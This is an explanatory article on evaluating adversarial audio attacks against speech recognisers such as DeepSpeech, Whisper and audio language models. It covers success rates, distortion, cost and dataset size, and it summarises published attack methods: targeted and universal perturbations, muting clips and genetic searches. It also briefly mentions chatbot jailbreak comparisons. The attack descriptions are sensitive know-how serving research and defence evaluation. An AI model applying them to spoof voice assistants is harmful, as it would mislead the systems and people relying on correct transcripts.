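# Evaluating adversarial attacks on speech recognition by success rate, cost and dataset size

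## What an attack on speech recognition is and what an evaluation measures

An adversarial attack on speech recognition deliberately alters a sound recording to make transcription software, called a speech recogniser, write down the wrong words. The alteration is usually small enough that a listener still hears the original sentence, perhaps with a faint hiss, while the recogniser produces a different sentence, gibberish or nothing at all. Voice assistants, dictation, live captions and meeting notes use text from speech recognisers, so a wrong transcript can lead to a wrong action.

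Researchers usually rank attacks on speech recognition by success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated rule for success. This figure doesn't include computing time, though one attack may need an hour per recording and another a fraction of a second. It also doesn't include the number of recordings tested, and a rate from 100 recordings is a rougher estimate than one from 5,000. Interpreting success rates takes some knowledge of how a recogniser works and what the attacker has to compute.

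### From waveform to text

A speech recogniser receives a recording as a waveform, a list of numbers that represent the movement of the air at the microphone. Each second of sound typically takes 16,000 numbers, so a five-second sentence takes 80,000, and an attacker who has the file can change any of them.

Most recognisers next compress the waveform into features. They cut it into short overlapping frames and record how much energy each frame has in a set of frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing. OpenAI's 2022 recogniser, Whisper, uses 80 bands and a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Some models, such as wav2vec 2.0, replace this hand-designed stage with features learned from the raw waveform, mostly using speech without transcripts (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025,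 *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*).

A neural network then turns the features into probabilities for letters or pieces of words, and a decoder turns the probabilities into text. In models that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network outputs probabilities for each frame over the letters, the space and a blank symbol. The decoder picks a symbol for each frame, merges repeats and then drops the blanks, so that "c c – a a t", where "–" is the blank, becomes "cat". Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol at every frame, while beam search keeps several candidate transcripts and compares their total probability. Encoder-decoder models such as Whisper instead generate the text one token at a time, and each token depends on the audio and the text so far.

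The choice of decoder can determine whether an attack succeeds, so a paper that names only the network describes the attacked system incompletely. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, developed a quieter variant of their attack that they could guarantee only against greedy decoding. Under beam search, the output was often close to the target sentence but didn't match it.

### What the attacker computes

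Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, in Mozilla's open implementation. Their formulation has lasted: Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, still test a defence against it eight years later. Given a recording $x$ and a chosen sentence $t$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a second waveform of the same length, that solves

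$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the recogniser and $x+\delta$ is the altered recording. The loss $L$ shrinks as the recogniser gives $t$ a higher probability. The term $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is the energy of the perturbation (the sum of its squared samples), $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is its largest sample in absolute value, and $\epsilon$ is the distortion limit, which no sample may exceed in absolute value. The constant $c$ sets how much weight reaching $t$ has relative to keeping the perturbation quiet.

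No formula gives the perturbation directly, so the attacker searches for it in repeated steps. In each step, or iteration, the attacker runs the altered recording through the recogniser, uses the network's weights to calculate how a small change in each sample would affect the objective, shifts all the samples slightly in the direction that improves it, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 iterations. Whenever they found a solution, they tightened the limit and continued until they could find no quieter one. They tried ten target sentences on each of 100 recordings, and all 1,000 attempts produced exactly the target text. The peaks of the perturbation were on average 31 decibels below the peaks of the speech. A single example took about an hour on one graphics card.

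That attack is targeted because it must produce a sentence the attacker chose. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, so the attacker replaces $t$ with the correct text and increases the loss instead of decreasing it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which follows the same loop but brings the perturbation back within a preset limit after every step. Carlini and Wagner required the attack to produce the chosen sentence and reported how loud the perturbation had to be, whereas untargeted evaluations more often fix the loudness and report how much of the transcript was wrong.

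### Access and reuse

Computing those gradients requires the model's weights, so the attack is white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs and has to work out how to change the input through repeated queries, where a query is one input sent and one answer received. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, point out that the answer may be only a transcript or may include probabilities, which give the attacker more information, and that making many queries costs money and may alert the operator.

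A transfer attack avoids most of those queries because the attacker builds the perturbation on a model they own and then uses it on another. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that gradient-based attacks almost never transfer, even between two copies of one architecture trained separately with identical settings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) responded in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* with examples that transferred from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft service. Part of the difference may depend on whether the models share a pretrained network. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that targeted examples almost entirely failed to transfer between conventionally trained recognisers, but that the target sentence was partly transcribed when the examples were moved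 between wav2vec 2.0 models built from the same pretrained network. Untargeted attacks, which only need to cause transcription errors, transfer more easily. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), recordings altered to fool the small version of Whisper caused the large version to make about one word error for every two words spoken.

Attacks also differ in how much of the work the attacker can do in advance. A per-recording attack like Carlini and Wagner's solves a new optimisation problem for each recording, and *DUAP* (2026) gives the computation this requires as the reason researchers turned to universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one sound, computed beforehand, that should work on recordings the attacker has never heard. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) built one by going through a collection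 of recordings repeatedly, adding a small correction whenever the current sound failed to spoil a transcript. Some universal attacks put the sound before the speech instead of over it. *Muting Whisper* (2024) did this with a 0.64-second clip that made Whisper return nothing in more than 97% of cases.

A generator is between the two. It is a network, trained once, that takes in new speech and outputs a perturbation fitted to it in a single pass. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.6 seconds to produce three seconds of perturbation, which is fast enough to attack speech while the person is still talking.

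### The recognisers under attack

DeepSpeech was the standard model to attack around 2018, and much of what people repeat about these attacks comes from experiments on it. In October 2022, *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) noted that comparisons of architectures had left out Whisper. Whisper and wav2vec-type models have since become the usual models to attack, along with audio language models, which connect a speech encoder to a large language model. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, joins the Whisper large-v3 encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) attacked 13 open models, including CTC and encoder-decoder systems.

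Results from older models do not automatically hold for newer ones. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried the muting attack on Qwen2-Audio. A 0.64-second clip, long enough to mute a mid-sized Whisper model, silenced none of the recordings, while a 3.2-second clip silenced nearly all of them.

### Scoring the text and the sound

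The usual measure of a damaged transcript is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest set of edits that turns the reference text into the recogniser's output, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. Suppose the speaker says "lock the front door at nine" and the recogniser writes "unlock the door at nine tonight". "Lock" has become "unlock" (one substitution), "front" has gone (one deletion) and "tonight" has appeared (one insertion). Three errors over six reference words make 50%.

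Character error rate applies the same formula to characters, and it can differ widely from word error rate. Carlini and Wagner note that getting "test sentence" transcribed as "test sentense" is of no use to an attacker. That error gives a word error rate of 50% but a character error rate of about 8% (1 in 13).

The word error rate can exceed 100% because the number of inserted words has no limit. Liu and colleagues report 118% for their untargeted attack. If the recogniser outputs nothing, the rate is exactly 100%, since every word counts as a deletion. An attack that produces babble can therefore score higher than one that produces silence, even though silence may suit the attacker better. For a targeted attack, the evaluator often uses the attacker's sentence as the reference, so a low rate is good for the attacker.

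Smaller choices also change the reported result. Neekhara and colleagues compared the altered output with the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording. Olivier and Raj used the true text, so in their evaluation mistakes the recogniser would have made anyway count towards the attack's success. Radford and colleagues found that standardising formatting, such as the spacing of contractions, cut word error rates on several datasets by as much as half. For the same experiment at their strongest setting, Xie and colleagues report a rate of 35.6% when they pool all the words in the test set and 49.6% when they average the rate sentence by sentence.

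For the sound, most evaluations report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation, and at 30 decibels it has 1,000 times, so a higher figure means a quieter attack. Olivier and Raj consider noise at 20 decibels low enough not to disturb comprehension and noise at 30 to 40 decibels roughly imperceptible, and they call both thresholds approximate. The ratio does not account for the effects of pitch and other simultaneous sounds on hearing. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses 30 decibels for its main tests and, for this reason, adds an attack shaped to human hearing.

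Decibel figures from different papers may not be comparable. Carlini and Wagner's figure of 31 decibels compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, whereas Xie and colleagues compare the energy of the two over only the three seconds they alter. Measured over a whole twelve-second recording of even loudness, the same perturbation would score 6 decibels better.

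### Success, distortion and cost

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, say that a workable attack must succeed, escape listeners' notice and be efficient. An evaluation therefore measures success (by the evaluator's own rule), distortion and cost, which may mean computing time, queries or money.

Improving one of these quantities can worsen another. For example, stopping Carlini and Wagner's loop early saves time but leaves a louder perturbation. Results also depend on the recogniser. Using 5,000 iterations, Olivier and Raj hit the target every time on a Transformer model, at 37 decibels. With the same number of iterations on an older recurrent model, they hit it only 66% of the time, at a much noisier 14 decibels.

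Cost is the quantity that papers have most often left out. Abdullah and colleagues tabulated 18 attacks on speech and speaker recognition and found no query count for 13 of them and no running time for 13. (One of the missing times is an oversight, since Carlini and Wagner did report a running time of an hour.) Leaving out cost can distort a ranking of attacks. Xie and colleagues found that their generator, which receives only the opening seconds of a recording, beat projected gradient descent, which had access to the whole recording. They credit the language model that predicts the speaker's next words. But a per-recording search under the same distortion limit could in principle have found any perturbation the generator produced, so the result probably depends partly on how long and how well the search ran.

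### Two meanings of dataset size

"Dataset size" can mean the number of recordings in the test set, which the evaluator uses to score the attack, or in the construction set, which the attacker uses to build it. A larger test set only makes the measured success rate more precise, whereas a larger construction set may improve the attack itself. Per-recording attacks have no construction set because the attacker computes each perturbation from the recording it will alter.

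| Work | Kind of attack | Construction set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | per-recording | none | 100 recordings, ten targets each |
| Pizarro and colleagues | per-recording | none | 100 English and 100 German recordings |
| Neekhara and colleagues | universal | 5,000 recordings | an entire unseen validation set |
| Xie and colleagues | generator | about 28,500 recordings | a separate standard test set |

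The names for these sets of recordings are easy to confuse. Attack papers tend to call the construction set "training data", a term also used for the speech from which the recogniser learned (680,000 hours for Whisper). Neekhara and colleagues call their unseen recordings a validation set in the text and a test set in the table of results. They report scores for both the construction set and the unseen recordings, which is good practice. At one distortion limit, their perturbation succeeded on 83.3% of the recordings it was built from and 80.5% of the unseen ones. Only the lower figure estimates how often the attack would succeed on a new recording. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used a harder test: they built their perturbation from audiobooks and scored it on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections, including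 banking calls and one-word commands.

### Who needs the numbers

Researchers who propose a new attack want to show that it beats older ones, and they usually run the older attacks themselves. Readers therefore have to check whether each attack had the same amount of time and the same distortion limit.

A weak attack makes any defence look good, so researchers need to test defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Pizarro and colleagues defend a recogniser by randomly switching the numerical precision of its arithmetic, then attack it with perturbations optimised for all the precisions at once. A defence can also succeed by making an attack harder without stopping it outright. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), attackers needed perturbations ten times larger to get even part of their sentence transcribed.

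Operators of voice systems want to know whether an attack would work on their own recogniser with their own users' speech, what resources it would take, and whether the queries would appear in their logs before it succeeded. They care less about which method performs best.

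## Deciding what counts as a success

An attack on a speech recogniser usually changes only part of the transcript. It may change one word, misspell several, or produce something close to the attacker's intended sentence. An evaluator therefore has to decide which of these outcomes count as successes, and published evaluations use different criteria.

### Rules in use

The strictest rule, which Carlini and Wagner applied to their targeted attack, requires the transcript to match the target phrase exactly. Qin, Carlini and colleagues used the same rule in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), where they attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser, and succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. Exact matching requires no judgement, but it counts a transcript with one wrong letter as a complete failure.

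Counting near misses can make the same attack look far stronger. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech using only its outputs and tried to produce two-word phrases. They report an exact match for 35% of recordings and an average similarity of 89.25% between output and target. They argue that a close match can still count because people and machines tolerate typos. The similarity figure is generous because they divided the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcript rather than the target. If the original has 50 characters and the target has 11, a similarity of 89.25% means about five wrong characters, nearly half the target. An attack that made the recogniser output nothing would score 78%.

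Neekhara and colleagues count an untargeted attack as a success when the character error rate exceeds 0.5, meaning that the number of character edits is more than half the length of the clean transcript. This threshold is a proxy for their aim of producing outputs from which nobody could work out the original sentence.

Xie and colleagues define the success rate as the share of recordings whose word error rate rises by at least an adjustable threshold, τ, compared with the clean recording. A τ of 0.10 requires a rise of at least ten percentage points. Because they subtract the clean error rate, the recogniser's ordinary mistakes don't count towards the attack.

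*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) alters only the soundtrack to attack models that answer questions about videos. It counts a success when the model answers correctly with the clean sound and wrongly with the altered sound, and it leaves out every question the model got wrong with the clean sound.

### Five transcripts under five rules

In an invented example, five people say "wake me up at ten" and an attacker wants the recogniser to write "open the door". The recogniser transcribes four of the clean recordings correctly and the fifth as "take me up at ten". The table shows scores for the five attacked transcripts, with the character error rate measured against the clean transcript.

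| Attacked transcript | Character error rate | Rise in word error rate | Exact match | Character error rate above 0.5 | Rise of at least 0.5 | Rise of at least 0.1 | Correct before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the door | 88% | 100 points | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| open the doors | 88% | 100 points | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| wait my up at tin | 24% | 60 points | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
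| wake me up at two | 12% | 20 points | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| take me up at ten | 0% | 0 points | no | no | no | no | left out |
| Success rate | | | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The same attack's success rate ranges from 20% to 100% across the columns, depending on the rule. None of the rules reflects the consequences of transcription errors very well. "Wait my up at tin" has three wrong words, but a reader could probably guess what the speaker meant. "Wake me up at two" has only one wrong word and would set the alarm for the wrong time, yet only the two loosest rules count it as a success. A voice assistant might also open the door if the transcript were "open the doors", which fails the exact-match rule.

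The success rates of real attacks also vary widely with the threshold. Xie and colleagues report that, at their strongest setting, the same perturbations on the same 1,850 recordings have a success rate of 76.5% at a threshold of τ = 0.10 and 14.6% at τ = 1.00. They also plot the success rate at every threshold in between, which lets readers apply their own and stops an author from choosing the most flattering one. An evaluator who wants to report a single success rate should fix the threshold before running the attack.

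Short sentences also need fewer errors to reach a given threshold on word error rate. To raise the rate by 100 points, an attack has to add as many errors as the sentence has words, so three invented words are enough for a three-word sentence. Even at τ = 0.10, one version of Xie and colleagues' attack succeeded on 91.2% of sentences with 6 to 15 words but on 74.9% of longer ones, probably partly because the attack always alters three seconds of sound, which cover more of a short sentence.

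### Which attempts to count

Excluding the cases that a model already gets wrong works well for questions with short answers. The main model that Hussain and colleagues attacked answered 95.6% of the clean questions correctly on one benchmark, so the rule removed few of them. Transcribing a whole sentence correctly is much harder. In Qin and colleagues' test, Lingvo had a word error rate of only 4.47% on clean speech but transcribed 58.6% of the recordings without a mistake. If every imperfect transcript counted as a success, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 41.4%.

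Keeping only the perfectly transcribed recordings solves that problem, but it would remove 414 of the 1,000 recordings, and the rest would probably lean towards short, clearly spoken sentences. The selection also depends on the recogniser, so two recognisers would be tested on different recordings. An evaluator who prefers this rule can compare recognisers on the recordings that all of them transcribe correctly, and also report the success rate over all recordings.

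The choice of target sentences also affects the denominator of the success rate. Carlini and Wagner picked targets at random but kept only those that DeepSpeech could in theory produce. The model outputs at most 50 characters per second, so a long sentence cannot fit into a very short clip. Qin and colleagues gave each recording a target about as long as its original sentence, because they considered it unrealistic to turn a ten-word clip into a twenty-word sentence. Both teams report a 100% success rate, but only for targets that met these restrictions.

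Attempts that use up the attack budget without succeeding must stay in the denominator as failures. Taori and colleagues ran a search that ended either when the recogniser wrote the exact target or after 3,000 generations, each a round of random changes and selection. If they had left out the searches that ran out of generations, their success rate would have been 100% instead of 35%. It would still have been 100% with a budget of 300 generations, even if the attack had succeeded on far fewer recordings. Crashed runs and refused queries belong in the denominator for the same reason, since the attacker got nothing from them.

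Some of those failed attacks might have succeeded in a longer run, so a success rate means little unless the evaluator states the budget it was measured under.

### Why success needs a distortion limit

With no limit on distortion, anyone can attack a recogniser successfully by replacing the speech with a recording of someone else saying the target sentence. Smaller changes to the limit also affect the success rate considerably. Neekhara and colleagues built universal perturbations under several limits. When the perturbation's peaks were on average about 42 decibels below those of the speech, the attack succeeded on 56% of unseen recordings. At 32 decibels below, it succeeded on 89%.

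Carlini and Wagner reached a 100% success rate partly because they let the loudness of the perturbation vary between recordings. The perturbations averaged 31 decibels quieter than the speech, and 95% were between 15 and 45 decibels quieter. If these values were spread evenly around the average, requiring every perturbation to be at least 31 decibels quieter would turn about half of the successes into failures. An evaluator who records the loudness of each success can plot the success rate against the loudness limit, so that readers can find the rate at the limit they care about.

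Decibels are only a rough guide to what people notice. Qin and colleagues shaped their perturbations using frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. In the final stage, they penalised energy above the level that the speech would mask, instead of limiting the perturbation's largest sample. They asked online listeners whether individual recordings contained background noise. Listeners heard noise in 19% of the clean recordings, 23% of those altered with Qin and colleagues' method and 66% of those altered with Carlini and Wagner's. Both attacks had a success rate of 100%, so the success rate alone could not distinguish between them.

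### A loud attack on Whisper

Hussain and colleagues' results on Whisper show what can happen when the limit is loose. They built ten-second sounds to confuse VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos. They optimised a recording of bells for seven different aims, some of which concerned attention, the weights that control how much the model draws on each part of its input. They then tested the seven sounds with read speech from audiobooks on Whisper large-v2, which they had not used to build the sounds.

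Distortion was measured with the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR), which works like the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio but ignores changes in overall volume. The table lists the sounds from loudest to quietest.

| Aim of the optimisation | SI-SNR | Success rate on Whisper | Rise in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less likely | −11.48 dB | 98.20% | 97.2 points |
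| All six other aims combined | −6.23 dB | 66.88% | 49.1 points |
| Change the audio encoder's output | −1.77 dB | 97.38% | 95.9 points |
| Reduce attention to the video | −1.02 dB | 17.99% | 10.0 points |
| Randomise attention | 0.05 dB | 11.29% | 6.2 points |
| Increase attention to the audio | 0.33 dB | 9.25% | 4.7 points |
| Change the model's internal states | 0.56 dB | 7.37% | 3.6 points |

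At −11.48 decibels, the perturbation has 14 times the energy of the speech, so a success rate of 98.20% may show little more than that Whisper fails when a much louder sound is playing. Hussain and colleagues conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion. Their figures support this only in part, because the design of the perturbation evidently matters too. The sound at −1.77 decibels did almost as much damage as the loudest one and far more than the one at −6.23 decibels. Another sound, only 0.75 decibels quieter than the one at −1.77, succeeded on 18% of recordings.

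Even the quietest of these sounds has nearly as much energy as the speech. Olivier and Raj's rough threshold for noise that doesn't disturb comprehension is 20 decibels, at which the noise has only a hundredth of the speech's energy. Hussain and colleagues did limit each sample, but they tried limits from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 is the largest value the audio can take. Limits that high hardly constrain the attack, so an evaluator should report the measured distortion as well as the limit. Hussain and colleagues also define success for answers to questions but not for transcripts, so the rise in word error rate is the easier column to interpret.

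### Random noise as a control

Any loud enough sound will cause transcription errors. An evaluator can find out how many of the errors come from the perturbation's design by adding random noise at the same loudness and scoring it under the same rule. Hussain and colleagues report no such control. A good one for their attack would have been the original recording of bells, played at the same level as each finished perturbation.

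As a control, Neekhara and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with uniform random noise under the same limit on the largest sample value. At their lowest limit, the perturbation succeeded on 65% of recordings according to the paper's text, but 56% to 57% according to its results table. Random noise succeeded substantially less often.

Noise and a perturbation with the same peak limit can still differ in loudness. If the limit is $\epsilon$, uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has an average squared value of $\epsilon^2/3$. An optimised perturbation can reach the limit in every sample, giving an average squared value of $\epsilon^2$. The noise may therefore have had as little as a third of the perturbation's energy, a 4.8-decibel difference in the attack's favour.

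Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their attack with white noise of equal energy. They added the noise to the same three seconds of each recording, also at 20 decibels, and the word error rate stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the clean rate of about 2%. The attack raised it to as much as 35.6%, a difference that loudness alone cannot explain.

White noise still differs from most perturbations in that it spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, while an attack may concentrate its energy at the frequencies of speech. Playing the perturbation backwards would be a stricter control, since reversal preserves the energy, the peaks and the overall mix of frequencies.

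### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a goal, given a definition of success, a population of goals and a set of conditions on the attacker. They set out two conditions for comparing two success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying probabilities to be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires each success rate to measure its underlying probability accurately.

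Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. In one published comparison, one method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%, but the first could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Adding patients would make both survival figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer.

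The 11-point difference between Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate and Neekhara and colleagues' 89% doesn't show which attack on speech recognition is better, because the two rates measure different things. Carlini and Wagner's figure is an estimate of the chance of producing a chosen sentence after a long search on the particular recording being attacked, with no fixed limit on loudness. Neekhara and colleagues' figure is an estimate of the chance that one precomputed sound, under a fixed loudness limit, will change more than half the characters in the transcript.

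The results of Taori and colleagues can be compared more fairly with those of Carlini and Wagner, since both teams attacked DeepSpeech, used the first 100 recordings of the same test set and required an exact match. Taori and colleagues reached a success rate of 35%, and Carlini and Wagner reached 100%. Some of that gap may come from Carlini and Wagner having the model's weights, but the teams also used different targets (two-word targets for Taori and colleagues, other random phrases for Carlini and Wagner) and measured distortion differently.

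Two results on transfer to Whisper differ even more. The perturbations that Xie and colleagues built on other recognisers succeeded on fewer than 9% of recordings against the small version of Whisper, at τ = 0.10. Hussain and colleagues report a 98.20% success rate on a larger version. But their attack had roughly 1,400 times as much energy relative to the speech, and it covered the whole recording instead of three seconds, so the two rates are not evidence that they found a better way to transfer attacks.

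Measurement validity raises a different problem. In jailbreaking, another language model often judges whether the chatbot complied, and it makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success probability, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then on average

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

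Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

A program can check for an exact match between two strings without error. For untargeted attacks, though, the evaluator usually wants to know whether a reader could still recover the meaning, and counting edits measures this imperfectly. The scoring errors can also differ between recognisers. A small disturbance might make one recogniser switch from "ten" to "10", which counts as a word error although both transcriptions are correct, while a recogniser that outputs only letters could never make this switch. Suppose the scoring rule catches every real success on both recognisers but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes on one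 and 20% on the other. If the true success rate is 50% for each, the measured rates would be 51% and 60%. Standardising the text before scoring removes many errors of this kind.

When a speech evaluation uses a language model as judge, it may count the judge's inconsistency as attack success. Hussain and colleagues used such a judge for videos that models had to describe freely, and all seven perturbations built on their main question set had success rates of at least 41%. On multiple-choice questions, four of the seven had rates below 20%. Free descriptions may be easier to spoil, but the higher rates could also come from borderline descriptions that the judge passes one time and fails the next. Running the judge on two differently worded descriptions of the same clean video would show how often its verdict changes without any attack.

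Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack. For speech, a person can read a sample of transcripts from every combination of recogniser and attack and check how often the scoring rule agrees with their own reading. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that flawed comparisons often cannot be repaired afterwards without detailed records. These records are small for speech, so evaluators can publish the spoken sentence, target, clean transcript, attacked transcript and measured distortion for every attempt. Other researchers can then rescore the attack under whichever rule they need.

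## Choosing the recognisers, the speech and the target sentences

A success rate describes an attack on a particular recogniser, with particular speech and a particular goal. An algorithm that nearly always succeeds on one recogniser may rarely succeed on another, and a short, common phrase is much easier to produce than a long sentence. The choice of recogniser, speech and goal can also change which of two attacks looks stronger.

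### One algorithm, two tasks

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an attack on a small recogniser that identifies single command words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which needs only the probability that the recogniser gives to each word. The algorithm makes many copies of a recording with different random noise, favours the copies that score highest for the target word, mixes pairs of them, occasionally adds more noise and repeats. The researchers used 500 one-second clips, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to get each clip recognised as each of the other nine words. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded within 500 iterations. When any wrong word counted as a success, the rate was 100%.

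Olivier and Raj ran the same algorithm on whole sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings that most researchers in this field use. They expected a full target sentence to be too difficult, so they chose the easier, untargeted goal. They also allowed 2,000 iterations instead of 500. The word error rate rose by only 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the recogniser.

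Both untargeted results can be expressed as word error rates. Each clip in the first experiment contained one word, so its 100% success rate is a word error rate of 100%. The highest word error rate on sentences was about 25%. Different distortion limits may explain some of the gap, but the tasks differ more. A command recogniser makes one choice from a short list, so the attacker only has to push one score above the others, whereas a sentence recogniser makes dozens of choices from a large vocabulary, and spoiling one word usually leaves the rest intact. A ten-second sentence also has ten times as many samples for a random search to explore.

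### Seven recognisers under the same attacks

Olivier and Raj wanted to know whether results from a few standard models held for newer designs. They attacked seven recognisers, all trained on LibriSpeech, so that differences between them would come mostly from their design. Two were encoder-decoder models. One used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes frames in order, and the other used a Transformer, which can relate any frame to any other directly. Two more recognisers used the encoders from these models and decoded their output with CTC. The remaining three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which also uses a Transformer. The researchers kept each attack's settings the same on every recogniser, except for the loudness limits, which they varied.

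The table shows their results for Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack and for the untargeted genetic attack, which they limited to an average signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels.

| Recogniser | Clean word error rate | Carlini-Wagner success rate | Carlini-Wagner signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
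| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded on the Transformers, with quiet perturbations, but worked less well on the LSTMs. The genetic attack showed the opposite pattern, with the largest rise in errors on the LSTM encoder-decoder, the hardest recogniser for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Projected gradient descent also worked less well on Transformers than on LSTMs. A researcher who had used only Carlini and Wagner's attack might have concluded that the move to Transformers had made speech recognition less secure, the reverse of what projected gradient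 descent alone might have suggested.

Olivier and Raj have no explanation for this reversal. Carlini and Wagner's attack was targeted and ran for 5,000 iterations, while projected gradient descent was untargeted and ran for 100, so the attacks differed in more than their algorithms. Running both with the same goal and number of iterations would show how much of the reversal comes from the algorithms.

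The encoder-decoder models also resisted these two attacks better than the CTC models did. Olivier and Raj suspect that part of this difference reflects a poor search rather than real robustness, because gradients tend to become less useful for guiding an attack as they pass through the extra layers of a deeper model. They point out that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which copes well with difficult optimisation problems, still succeeded every time on the Transformer encoder-decoder.

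### How the decoder affects universal attacks

Encoder-decoder models can be the easiest to attack with universal perturbations. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared an encoder-decoder model, a CTC model and a transducer, which moves through the frames in order and can output text at each one. All three had the same encoder design. The researchers built a four-second sound for each model and played it before the speech, aiming to make every transcript read "thank you". The attack succeeded on 99.9% of recordings with the encoder-decoder model, 36% with the transducer and none with the CTC model.

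The encoder-decoder model failed because its decoder can use any part of the audio. In one example, with the sound added over the speech, the decoder used only the opening seconds, wrote the target and stopped. A CTC model must output a symbol for every frame, including the frames of clean speech after the sound, so a fixed clip at the start has little influence on the rest of the transcript.

CTC models are still vulnerable to other attacks. Carlini and Wagner's per-recording attack always succeeded on DeepSpeech, a CTC model. When Lu and colleagues tried untargeted universal perturbations, the order reversed, with word error rates of 106% for the CTC model, 88% for the transducer and 76% for the encoder-decoder model. In most of their experiments, they let the added sound be as loud as the audio format allows, so their results are better evidence about decoders than about practical attacks.

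### Choosing the target sentences

Lu and colleagues also varied the target while keeping the recogniser (the encoder-decoder model), the speech and the four-second clip length the same.

| Target | Words | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 1 | 99.8% |
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 95.7% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 66.9% |
| "to be or not to be that is the question" | 10 | 1.6% |
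| a sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% |

Rare words, like long sentences, seem to be harder targets. "Carpe diem" has as many words as "thank you", and its success rate was only four points lower, but the sound needed to produce it was much louder, with a peak 11 decibels below that of the speech, compared with 24 decibels for "thank you". The researchers noticed that the sounds they built resembled the spoken targets, so the longest sentence may have failed partly because nobody could say 26 words in four seconds.

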